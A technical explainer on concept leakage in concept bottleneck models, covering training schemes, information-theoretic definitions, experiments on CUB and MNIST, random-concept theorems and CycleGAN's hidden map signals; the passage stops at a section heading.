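# Concept leakage: how information gets past interpretable bottlenecks in neural networks

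## Concept bottleneck models and the meaning of leakage

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first estimates a fixed list of human-readable properties of the input, called concepts, and then predicts a label from those estimates. A CBM for identifying birds might take a photograph, produce one score for "has black wings" and another for "has a hooked bill", and predict the species from those scores. Concept leakage happens when information other than the listed concepts reaches the label. For example, the score for black wings might also contain information about the species that has nothing to do with wings.

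*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and usual form. Classifiers with concepts in the middle already existed in 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues pointed out that almost any such network can be turned into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that encourages each unit to match its concept. The training examples need concept labels as well as final labels, but inputs at test time need neither.

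In symbols, an input $x$ comes with $k$ true concepts $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ and a label $y$. The concept encoder $g$ maps the input to concept scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$, the label head $f$ maps those scores to a label, and the whole prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The photograph affects the species prediction only through the $k$ concept scores. A user study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), used a CBM that separates two sparrow species with six concepts: "yellow nape", "yellow breast" and "solid belly" point to Le Conte's sparrow, while "brown crown", "white throat" and "striped breast" point to the Savannah sparrow. Anyone who can see the bird can check the six scores.

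### Training and concept scores

Training uses two losses. The concept loss $L_c$ measures how far the scores are from the true concepts, and the label loss $L_y$ measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- **Independent training** fits each part separately on true data. The encoder minimises $L_c(g(x), c)$ and the head minimises $L_y(f(c), y)$. At test time the head receives predicted scores, although training fitted it to true concepts.
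- **Sequential training** fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head to the encoder's outputs by minimising $L_y(f(g(x)), y)$.
- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimising $L_y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_c(g(x), c)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the label.

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and the middle layer need not resemble the concepts at all. As $\lambda$ grows very large, it approaches sequential training. Joint training matters for leakage because it is the only scheme of the three in which the label loss shapes the encoder. An encoder that includes some species information in its wing score lowers the joint loss. The other two schemes do not reward this, though their scores may still contain species information.

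On a bird identification task, Koh and colleagues measured species errors of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for a standard network. The average concept error was 3.4% for independent and sequential training and 3.1% for joint. Joint training therefore gained about four points of species accuracy with little change in concept error. Leakage could produce this pattern, but so could a harmless refinement of the concept scores, and the error rates alone can't distinguish the two.

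The form of a concept score also affects how much other information it can carry. The encoder's raw output for a concept is a logit $\ell$, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1 + e^{-\ell})$ turns it into a probability, so a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88. Logits and probabilities are both soft scores. Rounding the probability gives a hard score, here 1. A soft score can express doubt about a half-hidden wing, but its range of values also leaves room for other information, while a hard score has only two possible values. Some papers also use these terms to specify how a model is trained. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" for a model that is also independently trained, and "soft" and "logit" CBMs for models that are jointly trained.

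### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the label. Suppose the model gives "has black wings" a score of 0.2 on a photograph of a bird with black wings. The user sets the score to 1, and the head produces a new species prediction. Logits have no obvious true value, so Koh and colleagues set a corrected logit to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept is absent and the 95th if it is present. On the bird task, they corrected related concepts together because a person who looks at a wing can judge all the concepts about its colour at once.

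Interventions are appealing because people can often recognise a concept more easily than a label. Most people can see the colour of a wing without knowing the species. In medicine, a radiologist grading arthritis from a knee x-ray might notice that the "bone spur" found by the model is an artefact of the image, and correct that one value. Koh and colleagues simulated this with a model that predicts severity on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Interventions also let a user ask what the model would have predicted had the bone spur been absent. The answer applies only to the model, so changing a bird's wing score shows how the head uses that score, not what would happen if someone painted a real bird's wings.

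Researchers call a model intervenable to the extent that its label accuracy improves as users correct more concepts. But when Koh and colleagues trained the x-ray model jointly with a small concept weight, $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The head had adapted to scores that did not match the real concepts well, so the correct values were unlike the inputs it had been trained on.

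### Information, measured in bits

Defining leakage precisely requires some information theory. Suppose there are four equally common species. Species A has black wings and a hooked bill, B has black wings and a straight bill, C has pale wings and a hooked bill, and D has pale wings and a straight bill.

The entropy of a variable, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, measures uncertainty about its value. If $Y$ is one of four equally likely species, its entropy is 2 bits, so two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the species.

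Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, $I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$. Learning that the wings are black leaves two candidate species and reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the wing concept carries 1 bit of information about the species.

A concept set is complete when the input adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known:

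$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) \approx 0.$$

If the concept set includes both wings and bill, the concepts determine the species and the photograph adds 0 bits. Without the bill concept, a clear photograph adds 1 bit. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes incompleteness slightly differently, as $H(Y \mid C) > 0$. The two definitions agree whenever the photograph determines the species. They differ when the photograph is too blurred to help, because the species is still uncertain given the concepts but the photograph adds no information.

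### Two kinds of leakage and two routes

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the definitions compactly. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat{C}_i$ for the model's representation of it. Task leakage means that the representation says more about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Interconcept leakage means that it says more about some other concept $j$ than the true concept does:

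$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

A concept score can leak information about the label and about other concepts even when it classifies its own concept perfectly. Suppose the score for black wings is 0.9 for species A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. Rounded, it is right about the wings every time. But its four values identify all four species, so it carries 2 bits about the label, while the true wing concept carries 1. It also carries 1 bit about the shape of the bill, while the true wing concept gives no information about bills. If a user sees a bird of species B, correctly judges that its wings are black, and changes the score from 0.8 to 1, the new value is closer to the one for species A. A head that relies on these values may then switch to the wrong species, even though the intervention was correct.

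The inequalities can miss leakage because they compare totals. A badly trained score can lose information about its own concept, and this loss can mask the information it gains about something else.

In this example, the concept values carry the leaked information, but information can also bypass them. Some models give the head an additional input, so that the prediction becomes $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is a set of unlabelled numbers computed from the photograph. Any such path is a residual channel, also called a side channel or a bypass. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, make the same distinction between bypassing the visible scores and hiding structure within them. Espinosa Zarlenga treats $\psi(x)$ as a representation shared by all the concepts, so one pair of definitions covers both routes.

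Designers usually add a residual channel because their concept set is incomplete. If the bird model has no bill concept, the channel can supply the missing bit. But it can also supply the wing bit, in which case correcting the wing score may change very little. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct path from input to label prevents clean interventions on a single concept, because the path may also encode that concept.

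Residual channels, which bypass the concept scores, are easy to confuse with the residual connections found in most deep networks. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the next layer receives $h + F(h)$ instead of $F(h)$ alone, which makes deep networks easier to train. The encoders in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments are built on ResNet-18, which has many of these connections, but they sit inside the encoder and do not by themselves open a path around the scores. In a plain CBM, the head $f$ receives only the scores, so any information carried by residual connections in the encoder must still pass through the scores to reach it.

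### The CUB dataset and its incomplete version

Most experiments on leakage use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the images from Flickr and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label each one with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Caltech warns that some of the images also appear in ImageNet, on which many image networks are first trained, so the absolute accuracies of those networks on CUB may be inflated.

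Each attribute label came from a single worker, usually not a bird expert, and the labels are noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 concepts. Most later work has used this version.

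CUB's concept set counts as complete only because the vote gives each species its own fixed profile of concepts, so the 112 labels determine the species exactly. But a label that is right for the species may be wrong for a particular photograph, where the bird's belly may be hidden or its plumage juvenile. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels match the original per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. When they trained classifiers on the per-image annotations alone, the best one identified the right species 37.5% of the time, far below the 70% or more that common CBMs reach from the photographs. They do not treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the annotations contain mistakes and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label misses.

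Researchers study incompleteness directly with CUB-Incomplete, which keeps all the images and species but only 7 of the 28 concept groups (22 concepts). *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) lists the groups as bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. Its split has 4,796 training, 1,198 validation and 5,794 test images.

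In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary CBMs on both versions. The last column gives the mean concept AUC, which measures how well the scores rank images with a concept above images without it (50% is chance, 100% is perfect).

| Training scheme | Species accuracy, 112 concepts | Species accuracy, 22 concepts | Concept AUC, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
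| Independent | 60.25% | 44.82% | 93.65% |
| Sequential | 53.41% | 40.00% | 93.65% |
| Joint, probabilities | 74.95% | 59.73% | 93.58% |
| Joint, logits | 78.16% | 68.42% | 92.87% |

Every model loses accuracy when 90 concepts are removed, but the joint models stay well ahead. With 22 concepts, the joint logit model beats sequential training by 28 points, although its accuracy varied considerably between runs. In both schemes the head learns from predicted scores, but in joint training the label loss also trains the encoder. Since the concept AUC hardly differs between the schemes, the label loss seems to have added something to the scores that the AUC does not measure, probably leaked information.

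Researchers disagree about whether that is a defect. Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage undermines the purpose of a CBM. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not record. If the model encodes that information in the tumour grade, a clinician can neither follow its reasoning nor safely correct the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without any leakage must lose accuracy, and that some leakage is benign because interventions still work.

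## How a concept score comes to carry more than its concept

The four wing scores from the species example, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, can also determine a label that is unrelated to wing colour. Suppose half the birds in a collection have black wings, and half the birds of each wing colour migrate. Wing colour then doesn't help predict migration, so the true concept $C$ carries 0 bits about the label $Y$. The table shows how an encoder might assign the scores, and what happens when a user replaces them with the true values.

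| Wings | Migrates | Score | Prediction | Score after intervention | Prediction after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes | 0.9 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Black | No | 0.8 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Pale | Yes | 0.2 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Pale | No | 0.1 | No | 0 | No |

The rounded scores again give the correct wing concept for every bird, but each of the score's four values occurs with only one label, so the score carries the full 1 bit of information about migration.

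A head can use that bit only if it is flexible enough. As the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the correct answer alternates between no and yes, so a single cutoff gets at most three of the four cases right. Two hidden units of a common kind, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are enough to do better. The function

$$h(s) = -1 + 20(s - 0.1) - \tfrac{70}{3}\max(0, s - 0.2) + \tfrac{70}{3}\max(0, s - 0.8)$$

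equals −1, 1, −1 and 1 at the four scores. A head that predicts migration whenever $h(s) > 0$ answers yes between 0.15 and 0.5 and above 0.85, and makes no mistakes.

Now a user sets each bird's score to its true value. Label accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every rounded score was already correct, because the intervention erases the gap between 0.9 and 0.8, the only part of the score that carried information about migration. Setting the scores to their 5th and 95th percentiles, as Koh and colleagues did with logits, would give 0.1 and 0.9 and the same predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga lists this kind of accidental erasure among the standard arguments against leakage, but argues that suitable training can avoid it.

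### Soft scores preserve the layout of the data

An encoder can produce scores like these without being trained on the label. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset with the same structure as the bird example, made of points in the plane that cluster around four centres. The concept is absent at $(-1, -2)$ and $(1, -1)$ and present at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. Within each pair, the first centre has label 0 and the second has label 1, so knowing the concept does not help predict the label.

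The best straight boundary for the concept is the horizontal axis, and the four centres lie at signed distances of −2, −1, 1 and 2 from it. The sigmoid turns those distances into about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and the corresponding labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1, as in the table. Lockhart and colleagues trained a small neural network on the concept alone, then predicted each point's label from the three training points with the most similar scores. Soft scores gave an average label accuracy of 85.6% over 20 runs, while rounded scores gave 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

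Something similar happens in any encoder whose last step is linear. If $h$ is the feature vector the network computes from the input, the logit is $\ell = w^\top h + b$, which is the signed distance of $h$ from the decision boundary multiplied by the length of $w$. The sigmoid compresses these distances but keeps their order. To classify the concept correctly, the encoder only has to put each input on the right side of the boundary. The usual concept loss also rewards larger distances but does not make them equal. Any property of the input that varies with distance from the boundary therefore affects the score, whether or not it is related to the concept.

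Scores computed from shared features have another source of variation in common. Saralajew and colleagues wrote the score for concept $i$ as

$$s_i = w_i^\top h = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the features and the concept's direction. Only the angle measures how well the features match the concept, but the length $\lVert h \rVert$ multiplies every score at once. In a standard CBM trained on CUB, this length had a correlation of 0.575 with the number of concepts whose scores were close to their maximum. When they scaled all the vectors to length one, the saturation disappeared, but species accuracy collapsed. The length had evidently been carrying information about the species.

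The best-known demonstration of leakage without joint training comes from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Researchers had first blamed joint training for leakage and suggested training the encoder without the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested that remedy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the training and test images and balanced the odd and even digits. Both concepts were absent from every image, so their true values could not help predict the label, and the expected accuracy was 50%.

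With sequential training, a head given the two probabilities predicted parity correctly for 69% of the test images. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller encoder and, by their description, threes and fours. They measured 67.3% accuracy with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

This result is possible because training an encoder only on "absent" labels pushes its scores down without making them identical, even though the encoder could give every image the same score near zero. In effect, the network places its boundary beyond all the data, and some images still lie closer to it than others. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with the first principal component of the images, which is the direction along which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for the "is 4" score and −0.67 for the "is 5" score. A classifier given only this component predicted parity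 with 86% accuracy. The two scores therefore roughly tracked a property of the images that happens to separate odd digits from even ones.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) explain the digit result differently in *GlanceNets*. In their version of the test, the encoder learns only from fours and fives and then receives the other eight digits. They describe leakage as a kind of domain shift, where the model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Scores that separate fours from fives depend on features such as curves and strokes, which other digits also have to varying degrees. Better training on the two concepts can therefore make the scores more informative about the other digits.

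That account fits their version well. But in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, the training and test images contained the same eight digits, and the example with points in the plane involved no domain shift either. Distance from the boundary explains all three cases, while domain shift explains only one. This matters in practice because a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs, as Marconato and colleagues propose, would not be expected to reject ordinary test images.

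How much information gets through depends on details of the encoder that have little to do with the concepts. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts that were only partly relevant to a yes-or-no label. A network that received the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The encoder picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time, but a head trained on its raw outputs reached 95.9% label accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network trained directly on the features. Plots of the encoder's outputs showed the original data with only slight distortion. When the encoder ended in a sigmoid, which distorts distances more, label accuracy fell to 89.5%.

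The same three concepts therefore look much more useful with some output functions than with others. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that, in medicine, a model's score for "increased tremors" can predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves are not strongly related to the disease in the data.

Some of the extra information in a soft score reflects genuine uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues made a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for every point with label 0. A score near 0.5 therefore predicts label 0, and soft scores gave 99.7% label accuracy, compared with 51.9% for rounded ones. This also counts as leakage by the inequality for task leakage. But a person who knew that the model was unsure of the concept could follow the reasoning, whereas they could not if 0.8 and 0.9 stood for different labels.

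### Joint training rewards extra information

Joint training pushes the encoder to put label information into its scores, and the concept loss barely penalizes this. When the concept is present, as it is for the black-winged birds, the usual concept loss is $-\log_2 \hat{c}$ bits, where $\hat{c}$ is the score. An encoder that gives every black-winged bird a score of 0.85 has a loss of 0.2345 bits. One that gives 0.9 to those that migrate and 0.8 to the rest has an average loss of 0.2370 bits.

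So encoding the label adds only 0.0025 bits of concept loss, while it can lower the label loss by up to 1 bit. With the joint loss $L_y + \lambda L_c$, the second encoder does better for any $\lambda$ below about 400. The added concept loss is even smaller when the scores are more confident. Splitting 0.985 into 0.99 and 0.98 adds less than 0.0001 bits. The two probabilities are hard to tell apart, but their logits are about 4.6 and 3.9, a gap that a head can easily use. This is one reason logits leave more room for leakage than probabilities do.

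Parisini and colleagues show the same thing in trained models. Their example has two concepts, and the label is positive when at least one of them is present. They plotted the scores for the first concept. In a hard CBM, most scores before rounding lay near 0 or 1. In a jointly trained model with $\lambda = 1$, the scores also separated according to the other concept and the label, although the two models classified the concept about equally well. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the distribution looked more like that of the label than that of the concept. (Their measurements of how leakage changes with $\lambda$ belong with the methods for measuring it.)

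Training favours leakage most strongly when the concept set is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues drew three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ independently from a normal distribution centred on zero and gave the model seven nonlinear functions of them as input. The three concepts were whether each number is positive, and the label was whether at least two of them are. They then trained a model with only two concept units, one for $x$ and one for $y$.

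The best possible result from the two true concepts is easy to work out. If $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the label is 1, and if both are negative, it is 0. In the remaining half of the cases the label depends on $z$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best accuracy is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 75\%.$$

The best AUC follows in the same way from the share of positive–negative pairs that the concepts rank correctly, with ties counting as half. A tie occurs only when both cases have one positive and one negative concept, which has probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, so the AUC is $1 - \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.875$. A network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly these values. (The paper also estimates the maximum accuracy at about 83%, but that figure is a slip.)

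The jointly trained model with two units had an AUC of 0.999. Predictions based on the two concepts alone cannot exceed 0.875, so the units must have carried information about $z$. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by using each unit's output to rank inputs by each concept. The concepts are independent, so a unit that carried only its own concept would have an AUC near 0.5 for the others.

| Model | Unit for $x$, ranking $x$ | Unit for $x$, ranking $z$ | Unit for $y$, ranking $z$ | Third unit, ranking $z$ |
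|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts labelled | 0.9999 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.9995 |
| Two units, $z$ unlabelled | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.74 | none |
| Two units and a spare unit, $z$ unlabelled | 0.99998 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

Even the model with a complete concept set mixed its concepts somewhat. Removing the third concept made the mixing worse, but each unit still ranked examples by its own concept almost perfectly.

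The last row gives results for a natural remedy, which is to add an unlabelled unit in the hope that it will encode the missing concept. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other. An average of 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 therefore suggests that the spare unit encoded $z$ in some runs, sometimes with the sign reversed. But the units for $x$ and $y$ still carried information about $z$, and in some runs the spare unit also carried information about $x$ and $y$.

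This happens because the training loss is lower when the missing information is somewhere in the bottleneck, and no term in the loss requires that information to be only in the spare unit.

A head that is too simple creates a similar incentive. Suppose that the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear head can compute this from the true concepts, but joint training can make the encoder compute it and put the result in the scores. Parisini and colleagues tested the same linear heads on labels that were linear functions of the concepts and on labels that were not, and found more leakage with the nonlinear labels in 7 of 9 comparisons. Removing concepts from the training set increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

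On real photographs, the label loss can have a large effect. Saralajew and colleagues trained a network on CUB in which each concept score depends on a small patch of the image, first on the concepts alone and then on the concepts and the species together. To measure the species information in the scores, they trained a linear probe to predict the species from them. Joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. In the original experiments on CUB, joint training had barely changed concept accuracy. Limiting the encoder to small patches apparently forces a tradeoff between the two losses that an encoder with access to the whole bird can avoid.

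### Why decorrelating the concepts does not separate them

If concepts share information, another possible remedy is to make their representations uncorrelated. One such method, concept whitening, replaces a normalisation layer inside the network with one that removes the correlations between the layer's dimensions, then rotates them so that examples of each concept score highest on their own dimension.

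Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to images of the digits 1 to 6, with the label "less than 4". They aligned two dimensions with the concepts "is 1" and "is 2" and left out "is 3". Most runs failed to align both dimensions well, so they examined one that succeeded, which also passed the three purity checks proposed with the method. They then trained small probe networks on one dimension at a time. A probe could predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension, aligned or not, with more than 95% accuracy.

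Part of the explanation is that each dimension in this network is a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image. The purity checks first reduce the grid to a single number, but the probes received all of it. A head that receives the full grid could exploit the same information. In this network, however, the final layer received only the average of each grid, so the 95% reflects information in the representation that the prediction did not necessarily use.

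The other part is mathematical, because two variables can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Let $A$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $B = A^2$. Their covariance is zero because the positive and negative values of $A$ cancel, but $A$ determines $B$, so their mutual information is 0.92 bits. Whitening would not remove this dependence, and a nonlinear head could compute $B$ from $A$.

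Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend minimising mutual information instead of correlation when the true concepts are independent. They add that this may not be enough, since one dimension can still combine several unlabelled concepts. The final layer's weights were also misleading. The dimension aligned with "is 1" had a weight of 0.874 and the one aligned with "is 2" had a weight of 0.056, although the two digits matter equally for the label.

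### Many concepts together can identify the input

Even concept values with nothing hidden in them can identify an input if there are enough of them. A list of $k$ yes-or-no concepts has $2^k$ possible patterns, so eight concepts could in principle distinguish CUB's 200 species, since $2^8 = 256$. The concepts need not be meaningful. Suppose that someone assigns each species a random yes or no for every concept, by tossing a coin. Two given species then have the same pattern with probability $2^{-k}$. There are 19,900 pairs of species, so with 20 concepts the expected number of matching pairs is

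$$\frac{19{,}900}{2^{20}} \approx 0.02.$$

If twenty coin tosses set the concept values for each species, each species will almost certainly get a unique pattern. A head with a large enough lookup table could then identify the species from these values, even though the concepts describe nothing about it.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested meaningless concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again with parity as the label. For each concept, they drew a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values and marked the concept as present on one side and absent on the other. They trained one head on the true binary values and another on the soft scores of an encoder that had learned to predict those values. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs. A similar network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%.

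| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% |
| 5 | 72.19% | 80.62% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 50 | 78.18% | 89.68% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

Soft scores do better at every size, and the gap grows with the number of concepts. The hard values also do surprisingly well, but the random concepts may not have been entirely arbitrary. Each one compared a weighted sum of the pixels with a cutoff, and all the weights were positive, so it mostly measured how much ink was in the image. Even digits like 0 and 6 usually have more ink than odd digits like 1 and 7, which may explain both why the hard concepts predicted parity and why their accuracy levelled off near 78%.

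Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak, partly because they define leakage differently. Lockhart and colleagues hold that rounding prevents leakage completely, and Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of it by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues count the random hard concepts as a case of unintended information. A rounded score that always equals the true concept cannot violate the inequalities for task and interconcept leakage, but these inequalities apply to one concept at a time and do not measure what a hundred concepts reveal together. A rounded score that is sometimes wrong can also carry label information in its mistakes, for example if it errs mainly on certain species.

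In CUB, the usual labels give every bird of a species the same profile of 112 concepts, so an encoder can score perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its profile. Saralajew and colleagues trained a network on these concepts without the species label. A linear probe then identified the species with 72.1% accuracy from the soft scores and 72.6% from the rounded ones. Rounding removed essentially no information about the species because the pattern of yeses and noes already identified it.

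### A theorem about random concept layers

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gives an exact result for how many random concepts a linear model needs to let all the information through. The result applies to a common design in which a fixed pretrained network turns an image into a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. A linear concept layer then computes $k$ logits, $g(z) = W_c z$, and a linear head predicts the label from them.

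The theorem assumes that nobody has trained the concept layer at all. Each entry of $W_c$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. It also assumes that $z$ varies in every direction, so that its covariance matrix is positive definite. Write $v_{\max}$ for the largest eigenvalue of that matrix, which is the variance of $z$ along the direction where it varies most. Now take any linear function $f(z) = w^\top z + b$ that someone might want to compute directly from $z$, such as the score for one species. If $E(k)$ is the average squared error of the best linear head that sees only the $k$ random logits, then

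$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} v_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2, & k < d, \\[2mm] 0, & k \ge d. \end{cases}$$

The proof uses the fact that a linear head on the logits can produce any weighted sum of the rows of $W_c$, so it can match the part of $w$ that lies in their span. Its error comes from the part outside the span. The rows are random and have no preferred direction, so $k$ of them span a random $k$-dimensional subspace, which on average captures a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The remaining fraction is $1 - k/d$, and each unit of it adds at most $v_{\max}$ to the squared error. Once there are $d$ rows, they span the whole space with probability one, so this error is zero.

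A case with $d = 2$ shows how the head does this. Suppose the useful function is $f = z_1 - z_2$, and the two arbitrary "concepts" are $g_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $g_2 = 3z_1 + z_2$. Neither resembles $f$, but

$$-0.8\,g_1 + 0.6\,g_2 = z_1 - z_2 .$$

The head recovers $f$ exactly from $g_1$ and $g_2$, whatever they are named. With only one of them, it would usually make some error.

The result covers linear layers and unrounded logits, not hard scores. It shows that a suitable head exists, but not that training will find it. The bound is on squared error in the output, not classification accuracy. Within those limits, the result means that high label accuracy is no evidence that the concepts in such a model mean anything.

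Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB with a network that had already learned to recognise the 200 species, with 76.7% accuracy without a bottleneck. They inserted a random layer of 512 units and trained only the head, which could use between 5 and 30 units per species. Accuracy averaged 73.4%, compared with 69.1% for a CBM whose concepts came from a language model. Much of the random layer's accuracy came from the original network, whose features already separated the species. With features from CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, the random layer averaged only 40.1%. Accuracy also falls when each species can use fewer units, so limiting that number is one way to restrict leakage.

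Trained concepts can fail in this way too. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that several popular designs consist of two linear maps in a row. If the concept layer multiplies by $W_c$ and the head by $W_f$, the model computes $W_f W_c z$, which is a single linear map of $z$. They trained such models with irrelevant concept names, either random strings of letters or terms from an article on Roman law. On a set of 100 kinds of objects, accuracy stayed above 85% in both cases, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier without concepts.

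When Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the concept encoder, using random strings as concepts lowered the model's accuracy by about 25 points. The choice of concepts now mattered, but accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing. A nonlinear encoder stops the two maps from collapsing into one, but it does not prevent leakage in general, because the encoders in the digit experiments were nonlinear and still leaked.

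### A hidden photograph in a readable map

CycleGAN, which translates images from one style into another without matched pairs, hid information in a human-readable intermediate result before the term "concept bottleneck model" existed. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs.

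Two more networks learned to tell real images from generated ones, which pushed $F$ to make convincing maps. A second loss penalized differences between a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction $G(F(x))$. The intermediate map is readable, like a layer of concept scores, and $F$ and $G$ learn jointly, like an encoder and a head.

The photographs reconstructed from the maps were more accurate than the maps seemed to allow. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that had looked empty.

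They then added noise to the maps to find out what kind of signal carried the details. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too weak for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph lay in a faint, rapidly varying pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

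They also edited a tree into two different places in a photograph and recorded how each edit changed the map. The changes spread far beyond the tree's location. Adding both changes to the original map produced a reconstruction with both trees, so $G$ was responding systematically to the hidden pattern.

The cause is that a map holds less information than a photograph. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. A map with no hidden information therefore cannot support an exact reconstruction, just as two true concepts could not support an AUC of 0.999. The round-trip loss penalised reconstructions that lacked the missing details, while the loss on the map's appearance did not penalise variation too faint to detect. The two networks also adapted to each other, so that as training went on, smaller changes to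 a map were enough to make $G$ produce a chosen photograph.

Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra image channel for the missing details, so that $F$ would not have to encode them in the visible channels. The spare unit in the three-concept experiment was based on the same idea, but the labelled units still carried information about the missing concept.

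## Concept scores computed from the wrong part of the input

An encoder can score a concept correctly, without leaking extra information, while relying on the wrong part of the image. Suppose the concept is "black legs", and in some collection the birds with black legs are exactly the birds with dark heads. An encoder that measures head colour then gives every photograph the same score as one that measures leg colour. The two have the same concept accuracy, and neither score reveals more about the species than the true leg colour does. They differ only on a bird that breaks the pattern, such as one with black legs and a pale head.

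*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) calls the property that the second encoder lacks "locality". A concept's local region is a smallest set of pixels that determines the concept, and an encoder respects locality if pixels outside that region do not affect the concept's score. Locality is different from leakage, which concerns what information a score contains rather than where in the image the encoder gets it.

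### Why the training labels allow this

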